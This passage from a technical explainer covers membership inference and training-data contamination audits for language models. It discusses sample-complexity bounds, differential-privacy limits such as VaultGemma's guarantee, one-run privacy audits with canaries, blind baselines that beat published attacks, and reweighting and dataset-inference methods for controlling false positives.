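Haghifam and colleagues show that estimating the attacker's score to within 50% takes about d samples, as does estimating the whole covariance, even though the score is a single number. A simple attack estimates the covariance from about d reference samples and then runs a version of Dwork and colleagues' test. Near the dimension threshold, this attack uses about as many samples as the lower bound requires, so the bound has the right order of magnitude there. When d is much larger than the threshold, the attack uses more samples than the bound requires.

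The comparison between 1.01 million and 100 shows how the requirements scale, but it does not prove that an attacker with 500,000 samples would fail. Haghifam and colleagues work out only one set of constants, which rules out attacks only when R is below six millionths of the threshold and the threshold is at least 10¹⁹. With η below 1, a threshold that large requires more than 3 billion training records. They did not try to find better constants. The proof also lets the noise depend on the unknown covariance, so the attacker is uncertain about both the population and the algorithm. Whether a single fixed algorithm can be equally hard to attack is an open question.

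### Two ways to use reference samples

Most practical attacks compute a score from the target record and the model alone, and use reference samples only to decide how high a score is suspicious. A common method is to train "shadow models", which are copies of the model trained on reference data, and compute scores for records they did not train on. Each copy needs n samples, and a small fixed number of copies is enough to set a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. Attackers often train the copies on overlapping subsets drawn from only 2n samples.

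An attack that uses reference samples only to set its threshold gains little from more of them, because they make the threshold more precise without changing the score. In the example, such an attacker would stop gaining after some tens of thousands of samples. An attacker who uses the samples to estimate the covariance can benefit from a million of them, because the optimal score contains Σ⁻¹ and a better estimate improves the score.

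An auditor of a language model faces the same choice. The auditor can score each question by its average log-probability and use clean questions to set a cutoff. Or the auditor can learn from the clean questions which features, such as rare names or long numbers, make log-probabilities vary naturally, and build a score that gives those features less weight.

Some attacks with many more than n samples succeed where every attack with about n fails, so Haghifam and colleagues infer that existing privacy audits may underestimate what an attacker could detect. If a contamination test uses reference samples only to set its threshold, a negative result is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean. But they have not shown that better tests exist for language models, and in some settings a score that ignores the population is already optimal. The alternative they find promising approximates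 the training loss near the model's final weights. It would work badly for mean estimation, and published versions assume that the attacker can query second derivatives of the loss on the training set, which an outside auditor cannot do.

### What governs the best possible test

Mean estimation is only one learning problem. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, looked for the quantity that limits membership tests in general. They compare two pairs: a trained model with one of its training records, and a trained model with a fresh record. Their quantity Δ measures how different the joint distributions of these pairs are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If half the targets are training records and both kinds of error count equally, the best possible test has an accuracy of

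(1 + Δ)/2

At Δ = 0.1, no test is right more than 55% of the time, even if the attacker knows the weights, the population and the training procedure. In this balanced case, Δ is also the largest possible gap between power and the false-positive rate. Haghifam and colleagues' ratio √(d/(n + n²η²)) is therefore an upper limit on Δ for noisy averages.

Aubinais and colleagues then calculate how large Δ can be for several kinds of learning. When a regression model fits continuous outcomes almost perfectly, Δ approaches 1, because the model would almost never predict a new outcome so exactly. They also trained a neural network to fit a sine function. After 2,500 steps, its loss was below one millionth on every training point but on almost no new points, so a simple cutoff on the loss identified the training data.

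Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the model depends on the data only through a fixed number of averages. It also shrinks at this rate when there is a limited set of possible records. If record k has probability pₖ, then in the balanced case any training procedure that Aubinais and colleagues consider satisfies

Δ ≤ (1/(2√n)) Σₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

With 100 equally likely records and n = 10,000, Δ is at most 0.05, which limits accuracy to 52.5%. Each record appears about 100 times in the training data, so even a model that stored every count would reveal little about whether the target was a fresh draw.

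Δ describes a training procedure averaged over many possible datasets, not how exposed a particular trained model is. Aubinais and colleagues explain that asking how exposed a particular model is has no useful answer, because for any fixed training set there is a trivial test that happens to list the correct members. An auditor could not find that test without already knowing the training data.

### What carries over to language models

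The number 1.01 million cannot be converted into a number of reference questions, because a language model is not an average of its training texts and those texts do not follow a normal distribution. Nothing in a language model clearly corresponds to d either, since the number of weights and the number of tokens in a question both play different roles. It is also unknown whether the number of reference samples needed to audit a language model can grow with the square of the training set's size. Haghifam and colleagues' lower bound concerns the hardest populations, so an auditor who understands how clean scores vary might need far fewer samples.

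An auditor still needs to know how much clean log-probabilities naturally vary. Even with an accurate measurement of their average, the auditor can mistake natural variation for exposure. The reference samples must also come from the right population, which is difficult to arrange for a real benchmark.

Aubinais and colleagues' results have similar limits. They assume that the training records are independent draws, and their main theorem on overfitting covers regression. Predicting the next token is a classification problem, for which they have a result only in a narrow special case. Their formula for a limited set of possible records gives no useful upper limit on Δ for text, because most long texts are unlikely to recur. With a trillion equally likely texts and n = 10,000, the upper limit is 5,000, although Δ can never exceed 1. They left stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods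 developers use to train language models, to future work.

### From one item to a whole benchmark

These theorems all concern a single target, whereas a benchmark audit can pool evidence from many. A test that flags 49% of unexposed items and 51% of exposed ones is just good enough to win Haghifam and colleagues' game. Its efficacy is 0.04, so it is useless for accusing a developer over one item. But if every item in a benchmark was exposed, the test would reach 80% power with about 3,860 independent items, according to the item-budget formula.

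Pooling also lowers the dimension threshold for a fully informed attacker. If all m targets were training records, and m is small compared with n, adding their scores multiplies the signal strength by √m. With 500 targets, the threshold in the example falls from 1.01 million dimensions to about 2,000. If only a fraction α of the targets were training records, the signal is α times as strong.

The theorem about reference samples does not show how many samples a pooled test would need. Pooling averages out the randomness of individual items but does not correct a mismatch between the reference samples and the benchmark.

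## What differential privacy and privacy audits imply

More reference samples make a membership test more accurate, but training a model with differential privacy guarantees a limit on how accurate any such test can be. Developers use differential privacy to protect people whose data they train on, and it limits tests for benchmark items in the same way.

Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible models,

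P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the record) + δ

and the same holds with the two training sets swapped. The probabilities come from random noise that the developer adds during training. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is usually tiny.

Now let S be all the models that a contamination test would flag. The probability on the left is then the test's power, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, so

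power ≤ e^ε·τ + δ

This limit applies even if the auditor has the weights, unlimited queries and perfect knowledge of the population. At ε = 1 and τ = 1%, ignoring δ, power is at most 2.7%. An auditor who initially gives an item a 50% chance of having been in the training data cannot become more than 73% sure that it was, because the evidence can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most e:1.

### From one item to several

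The limit weakens quickly when a developer trains on several items. An auditor can think of three items as three additions to the training set, each of which may multiply the probability of a flag by e^ε. For k items this gives

power ≤ e^(kε)·τ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

This property is called group privacy. With ε = 1 and τ = 1%, the limit on the test's detection rate is about 20% for three items. For five items it is 148%, which is no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models the test does not flag gives a second limit, but it is still 99.3% for five items.

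Real tests can reach these upper limits, as a simple example shows. Suppose a developer publishes only the number of benchmark items in the training data, plus random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1. This satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0. An auditor who wants a 1% false-positive rate flags the developer if the published number exceeds 3.91.

| Items in the training data | Upper limit on power | Power of the test on the noisy count |
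|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The auditor has almost no chance of proving that one particular item was in the training data, but can easily detect that a set of ten was. Privacy protection for each item can therefore make it nearly impossible to prove that a single item was used, while an auditor can still detect a whole benchmark.

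### A language model with a privacy guarantee

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, it computes how each record in a random batch would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds up the results and adds normally distributed noise. The size limit stops any single record from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect it still has.

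Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, a test for one sequence can therefore have at most 7.4% power. The limit rises to 55% for a test of two sequences together, and for three the guarantee gives no useful limit.

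The guarantee applies to each training sequence rather than to each benchmark question. Google packed short documents together, so a single sequence might contain ten short questions, and the 7.4% limit would then apply to all ten together. But copies of one question on ten websites could end up in ten sequences. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, reports that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many.

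Tests of memorisation fit this description. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no case of it reproducing the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained without differential privacy. In one case it completed a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that would be practically impossible to guess. Diwan and colleagues could not check whether these passages were in VaultGemma's training data. If they appeared there several times, the result is compatible with the guarantee.

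Training with such protection makes a model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8. Google says VaultGemma is roughly as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Most released models are trained without differential privacy, so they have no guaranteed ε to limit what an auditor could prove about them.

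### Auditing by repeated retraining

A privacy audit applies the same inequality in reverse. If a membership test has more power than a claimed ε allows, the claim must be false. Rearranging the inequality gives

ε ≥ ln((power − δ)/τ)

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, while an audit gives a lower one. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, there is a mistake in the proof or the code. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a variant of DP-SGD whose designers divided each record's gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of afterwards, so they added far too little noise for the privacy they claimed.

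*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the classic audit. The auditor chooses a dataset and a canary, which is a record whose presence the auditor will test for. Before each training run, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include the canary. The auditor trains the model, computes a score for how strongly the model indicates that the canary was included, and repeats this process many times. The auditor guesses "included" for every run whose score is above a threshold, counts the false positives and false negatives, and calculates how high the true error rates could plausibly be.

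Even a perfect record of guesses can prove only so much. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and makes no errors. The true error rates could still be as high as 0.3%, taking a 95% confidence limit for each. The largest ε that the auditor can certify is therefore

ln(0.997/0.003) ≈ 5.8

If both limits must hold together with 95% confidence, the figure is 5.6. Certifying ε = 8 would take about 8,900 error-free runs on each side. With enough runs and the right pair of datasets, the result approaches the true ε for any algorithm, but nobody can afford to train a large language model thousands of times.

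### Auditing in one run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many runs with many canaries:

1. Prepare m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once on the included canaries and the rest of the training data.
3. Score every canary, for example by how much training reduced the model's loss on it.
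4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the others.
5. Count the correct guesses.

The coin flip gives each canary even odds of being included. Differential privacy with δ = 0 means that the trained model can be at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. After seeing the model, the auditor can therefore have odds of at most e^ε to 1, so a guess is correct with a probability of at most

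e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

This remains true if the auditor learns how the coins for earlier canaries landed. Steinke and colleagues therefore take the canaries one by one and prove that the probability of at least k correct guesses out of r is no higher than under a Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) distribution, which describes the number of heads in r independent flips of a biased coin. When δ is above zero, they add a correction. Earlier researchers had also tested many canaries in one run, but their calculations treated the guesses as independent, although they all came from the same model. Steinke and colleagues' proof does not need that assumption.

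Suppose 75 out of 100 guesses are correct. If 75% were the true rate, ε would be at least ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. But the auditor may have been lucky, so the certified value must be lower. A coin that lands heads 66.9% of the time has a 5% chance of producing at least 75 heads in 100 flips, and this rate corresponds to ε = 0.70. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 0.70.

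It is much easier to show that the canaries had any effect. If they had none, each guess would have a 50% chance of being correct, and the chance of 75 or more correct guesses out of 100 would be about 3 in 10 million. At a 5% false-positive rate, 59 correct guesses would be enough to show an effect. But a large ε is hard to certify from few guesses. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 give a lower limit on ε of only about 3.5.

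Steinke and colleagues tested the method with 5,000 canaries on a 16-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. The auditor could see every update during training, whereas white-box access provides only the final weights and activations. The auditor could also insert artificial canaries that each affected a single weight. For models trained with ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the certified values were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

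These values are somewhat too high. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge reduces the confidence level. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) reproduced the experiment and corrected for this choice, which lowered the certified value by 34% at ε = 1 and 13% at ε = 8.

An auditor who sees only the final model and plants ordinary images learns much less. Steinke and colleagues found that the result weakened as they added more of the other training data. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), audits of image classifiers trained with ε = 8 certified average lower limits on ε of only 0.12 to 0.15 with random canaries, and 0.39 with canaries optimised for detection. The results vary a lot between training runs. At ε = 1, every type of canary in *Detectability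 without Interference* (2026) gave a lower limit close to zero.

### When one run is enough

More guesses can narrow the gap between the certified and true values of ε. In an idealised case where 98.2% of guesses are correct, the highest rate that ε = 4 allows, 10,000 guesses certify a value of 3.87. But for some algorithms, a large gap remains however many canaries the auditor uses.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identified three causes and illustrated each with an algorithm that has no privacy protection at all, meaning that ε is infinite:

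- Few records are exposed. An algorithm that publishes one random record from its dataset reveals that record completely. The auditor has to guess about many others, and is right only about half the time.
- The damaging output is rare. An algorithm publishes its whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. On average, a fraction ½ + p/2 of the guesses are correct, so at p = 1% the auditor does barely better than chance.
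- The records interfere with one another. An algorithm publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew about all the other canaries could work out the last one, but the one-run auditor doesn't know about the others and is right half the time.

Keinan and colleagues prove that these three effects account for the entire gap that remains once sampling error is negligible. Their condition for closing the gap uses a canary's privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely the observed output is with the canary included than with it excluded, or the other way round. The calculation averages over what the auditor does not know about the other canaries. A one-run audit can approach the true ε if and only if the number of canaries with a privacy loss close to ε grows without limit as the auditor adds more canaries. Any algorithm that processes each record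 separately meets this condition.

DP-SGD adds records together, so canaries may interfere with one another. Xiang and colleagues treat each coin flip as one bit sent through a noisy channel, and prove that such interference prevents the auditor from reaching the lowest error rate that the privacy guarantee allows. They conclude that an audit with n canaries needs at least n independent sources of noise. An algorithm that publishes a noisy list of d numbers has enough sources if d is at least n, because each canary can then affect a different number. If d is much smaller than n, they recommend multiple runs.

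Keinan and colleagues' simulations complicate this advice. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 weights and ε = 2, and made 100 guesses in each audit. The average certified value was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight, despite the interference. This is compatible with Xiang and colleagues' argument, which concerns the accuracy of guesses about all the canaries, because Keinan and colleagues let the auditor guess only about the most extreme scores. More canaries produce more extreme scores to choose from, although too many make the interference worse. Both values are far below 2. Even with the best possible accuracy, 88 correct guesses out of 100, an audit would certify only about 1.5, so about a third of the shortfall would remain.

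Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, so that the auditor can subtract the effects of known canaries. In a simplified, single-step version of DP-SGD, this made additional canaries helpful even when many shared the same weight.

### Using the scores instead of yes/no guesses

Converting a score into a yes/no guess discards information. Steinke and colleagues illustrate the loss with 100,000 coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, to which they add normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. This satisfies differential privacy with ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their best audit gets 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right, yet certifies only that ε is at least 2.675. Making more guesses lowers the accuracy, while making fewer increases the sampling error. The proof must also cover unusual algorithms that occasionally reveal many records at once. This multiplies the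 effect of δ by about 1,300 here, so even a δ of 10⁻⁵ noticeably affects the result.

Xiang and colleagues obtained nearly exact results for noise of this kind by testing the whole trade-off between false positives and missed detections, instead of a single pair of ε and δ. But on real training runs with 10,000 canaries, their results were still below the true ε.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that a canary's score in DP-SGD is approximately normally distributed, because it is the sum of thousands of noisy contributions. The paper fits one normal distribution to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded ones. It then finds the smallest ε consistent with the two fitted distributions, allowing for uncertainty in the fit.

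They compared this with Steinke and colleagues' method and a later refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, using a 16-layer image classifier, 5,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 8. They also introduced errors into the training code to see which audits would detect them.

| Error in the code | True ε | Certified by Steinke and colleagues' method | Certified by Mahloujifar and colleagues' method | Certified by Agrawal and colleagues' method |
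|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual size limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records sampled twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes an error when it certifies a value above 8. Agrawal et al.'s method exposed all three errors, Mahloujifar et al.'s exposed two, and Steinke et al.'s exposed none.

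The improvement depends on the additional assumption that the scores follow normal distributions, without which the 95% confidence level does not hold. This requires the other training data to contribute almost nothing to a canary's score. Agrawal and colleagues checked the assumption and found close agreement in their experiments. The three errors they studied change the size of the signal or the noise but leave the scores approximately normal. An error that occasionally revealed a whole dataset would not leave them approximately normal, and the method might miss it. The auditor also needs to see every update during training, as in the earlier experiments.

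Their settings also show that a real test can have much less power than the limit e^ε·τ + δ. According to their formulas, including a canary raises its score by about 1.56 standard deviations. A test of one canary with a 1% false-positive rate then has about 22% power, although ε = 8 allows power up to nearly 100%. The value of ε reflects the most revealing outcomes, even if they are very rare, so a large ε does not mean that an auditor can reliably detect a single item.

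### What the coin flip provides

A privacy auditor usually has stronger signals to work with than a contamination auditor. Privacy auditors can plant canaries, which can be artificial records designed to leave a clear trace, and they can often watch the training. A contamination auditor has to use the questions already in the benchmark and usually sees only the finished model.

More importantly, a privacy auditor decides by coin flip which canaries go into the training data. The included and excluded canaries therefore differ only by chance before training, and the auditor knows how often guesses would be correct if training had no effect on the scores. A contamination auditor cannot randomise in this way, because the developer has already trained the model. The training data may include the whole benchmark, and any questions known to be absent usually come from a different source.

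Suppose a contamination auditor mixes published benchmark questions with newly written ones, uses the model's probabilities to guess which are which, and gets 75 out of 100 right. The binomial formula would again give a probability of about 3 in 10 million, but this would not be a valid p-value for contamination, because a difference in wording between the two groups could produce the same result. A benchmark's publisher can avoid this problem by choosing at random which questions to release, but an auditor cannot add that randomization afterwards.

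## Why the false-positive rate is unknown for an ordinary benchmark

To support an accusation, an auditor needs to know the test's false-positive rate. In *Position*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that an outsider cannot determine this rate for ordinary published text. They consider a data owner who wants to prove to a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on a particular text. A benchmark's publisher is in the same position.

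### The comparison an outsider cannot make

Zhang and colleagues start by making the null hypothesis precise. Suppose that a developer has collected training data that includes a text x. The developer flips a coin to decide whether to remove x, and then trains the model. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed x, so the false-positive rate is

P(the test flags the model, given that the developer trained it on the same data without x)

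The text is fixed here, and the probability comes from the randomness of training. To estimate it directly, an auditor would train many models on the same data without x and count how often the test flags them. Researchers can do this with small models. An outsider who audits a commercial model does not know the rest of the training data or the training procedure. Even if the auditor knew both, retraining a large model would be too expensive.

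Auditors therefore usually run the test on the one model they have, using other texts that were not in its training data, and report the fraction flagged. This fraction estimates a different probability from the false-positive rate for x, and Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two differ greatly. Suppose a model trained without x has a loss on x of 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half. (A low loss means the model predicts the text well.) Its loss on every other text outside the training data is always 1. The auditor flags any text with a loss below 0.5. The test never flags the other texts, so the auditor estimates a false-positive rate of 0, but the true rate for x is 1/2.

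Pooling many items does not solve this problem. If all 500 items in a benchmark behaved like x, independently of one another, their average loss would be close to 0.5 in almost every training run. The average for the other texts would still be 1, so a test that compared the averages would flag almost every clean model.

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of proof, including long verbatim recitation and tests that rely on a random choice made before publication. They object to tests on ordinary text, where the auditor has to find comparison texts afterwards.

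### Comparison texts from after the training cutoff

The easiest comparison texts to find are those written after the developer collected the training data. WikiMIA, a dataset for evaluating membership inference, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training texts and pages about events from 2023 onwards as comparison texts. A test can do well on this dataset just by distinguishing old pages from new ones.

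Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well someone could do without the model. Their "blind baselines" never query it. One of them looks for dates in a passage and guesses that the passage is a training text if the latest date is before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, this rule identifies 52.3% of WikiMIA's training texts. A classifier that only considers which words occur in the passage identifies 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Blind baselines also beat the best published attack on seven other datasets:

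| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Power at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one month | Power at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Power at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
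| LAION-MI (image captions) | Power at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Power at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Researchers had tried to remove such differences from some of these datasets. Both groups in the Gutenberg dataset contain only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the format of its prefaces between the two collection dates, for example by replacing ".htm" with ".html" in links. Even without the formatting, a blind baseline identified 16.6% of the training books at a 1% false-positive rate. A gap of one month can also introduce differences. ArXiv papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from a conference template.

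Most of the blind baselines learned from labelled examples, which is an advantage over an attack that only uses token probabilities. The attacks may therefore have got some information from the models even though the baselines scored higher. But because a baseline can score that high without access to the model, a high score on these datasets is not evidence of training.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) produced false positives directly in *LLM Dataset Inference*, using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They replaced WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia passages from the Pile's validation set and compared these with WikiMIA's newer pages, so neither group had been in the training data. Min-K% Prob, a popular attack that averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, still told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.7. When the researchers compared Wikipedia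 passages from the Pile's training and validation sets, its AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

When the comparison texts are better matched to the training texts, attacks can still tell them apart, but only weakly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a dataset that matches the two groups on three characteristics and checks the comparison texts against the training corpus. The best of 18 attacks reached an AUROC of 0.68. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that results are weak because a single pass over a huge dataset may leave little trace of any one text, and because texts outside the training data often share many phrases with texts inside it.

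Newly written benchmark questions may likewise refer to more recent events than old ones do, and their authors may have made them harder because models have improved.

### Matching and reweighting

An auditor can try to select comparison texts that closely resemble the suspect ones, using an algorithm described in *Nob-MIAs* (2024). The algorithm trains classifiers to tell known training texts from other texts by their content alone, then keeps the texts the classifiers are least certain about. It can keep at most a quarter of the known texts in each group. If an auditor could use only 125 of a benchmark's 500 items, the smallest detectable exposed fraction would double, from 22% to 44% at an efficacy of 0.5, even with the clean average known exactly.

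Another approach is to compare texts published just before and just after the training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why this test is weak. It can only support claims about texts from just before the cutoff, and the developer may have collected a given source long before then, in which case none of the suspect texts were in the training data. Older texts have had more time to spread across the web, so a model is more likely to have memorised them. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, because some developers add later data. Most benchmarks can't be tested this way, because their publishers release all the items at once.

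Matching can also leave differences in unusual texts. The captions in LAION-MI were selected to be hard to tell apart on average, but the comparison captions were machine translations into English. Das and colleagues noticed that certain characters, such as Cyrillic letters and non-breaking spaces, occurred almost only in the training captions. These characters were rare, but a test with a low false-positive rate depends on rare, extreme cases.

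Reweighting keeps all the texts but gives more weight to comparison texts that resemble the training texts. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat inclusion in the training data like a treatment in a medical study without random assignment. They train a classifier to estimate π, the probability that a text with given features belongs to the training group, and give each comparison text a weight of

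π/(1 − π)

A comparison text with π = 0.9 gets a weight of 9, and one with π = 0.1 gets a weight of 1/9. Even and colleagues tested this reweighting on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, after fine-tuning it on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With titles from Trump's second administration as the comparison, the attack had an AUROC above 0.95. Reweighting reduced this to about 0.6, close to the result with held-out Biden titles. For Pythia-12B, reweighting largely removed the apparent signal on arXiv papers, GitHub code and medical articles.

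The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of training text must also have some chance of appearing among the comparison texts. If π is close to 1, a few comparison texts receive very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, use a similar correction to audit privacy without retraining, and also need overlap. They describe an extreme case in which the algorithm's output does not depend on its training data at all. If the training texts are books from before 2020 and the comparison texts are from after 2023, an uncorrected audit will still falsely detect leakage, because a book's vocabulary and topics reveal which group it belongs to.

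In *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) instead predict the scores that well-matched comparison texts would have had. They use the available comparison texts to fit a model that predicts a text's score from its features, then apply it to the training texts. The prediction can fail if the training texts lie outside the range of the comparison texts, or if texts with the same features score differently in the two groups. To estimate the error, they fit the model to some of the comparison texts and predict the scores of others that are more like the training texts. They subtract an allowance for this error from the final result.

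Differences that the features do not capture remain a problem for benchmarks. Two mathematics questions can have similar wording even though hundreds of web pages discuss one and none discuss the other. A model may assign a higher probability to the widely discussed question even if its developer excluded the benchmark from the training data.

### Unpublished drafts

Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could test whether a model was trained on a book by comparing the published version with earlier drafts, because the developer could have trained only on the published one. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version usually differs from a draft in quality and completeness, so a model might give it a higher probability even without having trained on it.

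A further objection applies even if the author chose the published version at random. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" just as likely as "Harry Potter". Suppose a developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still give the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. For a fair comparison, the auditor would need a model trained in a world where Rowling had published the other version and people had written about that one instead.

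The same thing can happen when a benchmark's publisher keeps some questions private. Papers and blog posts discuss the published questions but not the private ones. If they quote the questions, a model trained on the pages is contaminated under the definition that includes close variants, even if its developer never downloaded the benchmark. If they only discuss the topics or people mentioned in the questions, a positive result is a false positive. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether to claim that the developer used the benchmark's file, that the training data contained the questions in some form, or merely that publication affected the training data.

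### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference for language models because they found single-text attacks so unreliable. The procedure has four steps:

1. The data owner provides a suspect set and a private comparison set from the same distribution. The auditor divides each into parts A and B.
2. The auditor computes 52 membership scores for every text, using the model's token probabilities. Some scores compare the text with a slightly altered version, and others compare the model with a second model.
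3. Using only the A parts, the auditor fits a linear regression that predicts from the scores which set a text came from. This gives more weight to the scores that work best for the kind of text in question.
4. The auditor applies the fitted formula to the B parts and uses a t-test to check whether the average results for the two sets differ in the direction expected from training.

The separate B parts matter because a regression on 52 scores will find some chance patterns in the texts used to fit it. Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random divisions and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). This is strict, since ten p-values of 0.02 combine to 0.18, which would not pass their threshold of 0.1.

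Maini and colleagues tested the procedure on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and on 20 subsets of the Pile, such as arXiv papers and Wikipedia. With 1,000 texts and the 12-billion-parameter model, the p-value was below 0.1 for every subset and often below 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. The signal was stronger in larger models and in models whose training data contained duplicates. When they compared two halves of the validation set, neither of which had been in the training data, all 20 p-values were above 0.1. If these comparisons were independent, 20 correct results would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%.

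The good results depend on the Pile's training and validation texts coming from the same distribution within each subset, which made training the only systematic difference between them. Without such a division, the regression in step 3 can produce false positives, because it will use any difference between the two sets that affects the scores. For example, if the suspect questions are more polished than the private ones, the regression can learn to detect that polish instead of training.

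Few data owners have a suitable private set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) calls this a critical bottleneck and adds that a private set may end up in someone's training data once its owner discloses it. The paper proposes generating artificial comparison texts instead and correcting for any differences between them and human-written texts.

Zhang and colleagues accept that researchers can evaluate such tests properly on Pythia, but argue that a low false-positive rate on the Pile does not establish a low rate for a different model and text. Maini and colleagues themselves list the matched private set as a requirement, so the two groups disagree mainly about how often data owners can meet that requirement.

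### Error control with exchangeable texts

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, prove what an auditor can conclude if the requirement is met. To use their framework, the auditor needs token probabilities, reference documents that were not in the training data, and a small set of documents already known to be inside or outside it. The auditor uses this last set to learn how to combine several membership scores, and an outsider might need the developer's help to obtain it.

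The framework can answer three questions. The first is whether a particular document was in the training data. The auditor divides the document into passages and compares each with passages from other documents outside the training data, which gives a p-value for each passage. A passage with p-value p adds cot(πp) to the document's total, which the auditor then divides by the number of passages. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing, 0.1 contributes about 3, and 0.001 contributes about 318, so one very suspicious passage can outweigh many ordinary ones. The auditor then compares the document's score with those of n₀ reference documents:

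p = (1 + number of reference documents that score at least as high)/(n₀ + 1)

This p-value is valid if a suspect document that was not in the training data is exchangeable with the reference documents. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so with 99 reference documents, the chance that it is higher than all of theirs is at most 1%. The auditor does not need to retrain the model, because the probability comes from which document happened to be the suspect one.

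A second test checks whether a collection as a whole differs from the reference documents. It measures how far apart the two groups' scores are, then shuffles the group labels many times to estimate how often chance produces a difference at least as large. Its null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same distribution of scores, so a significant result can also come from a difference in topic or style.

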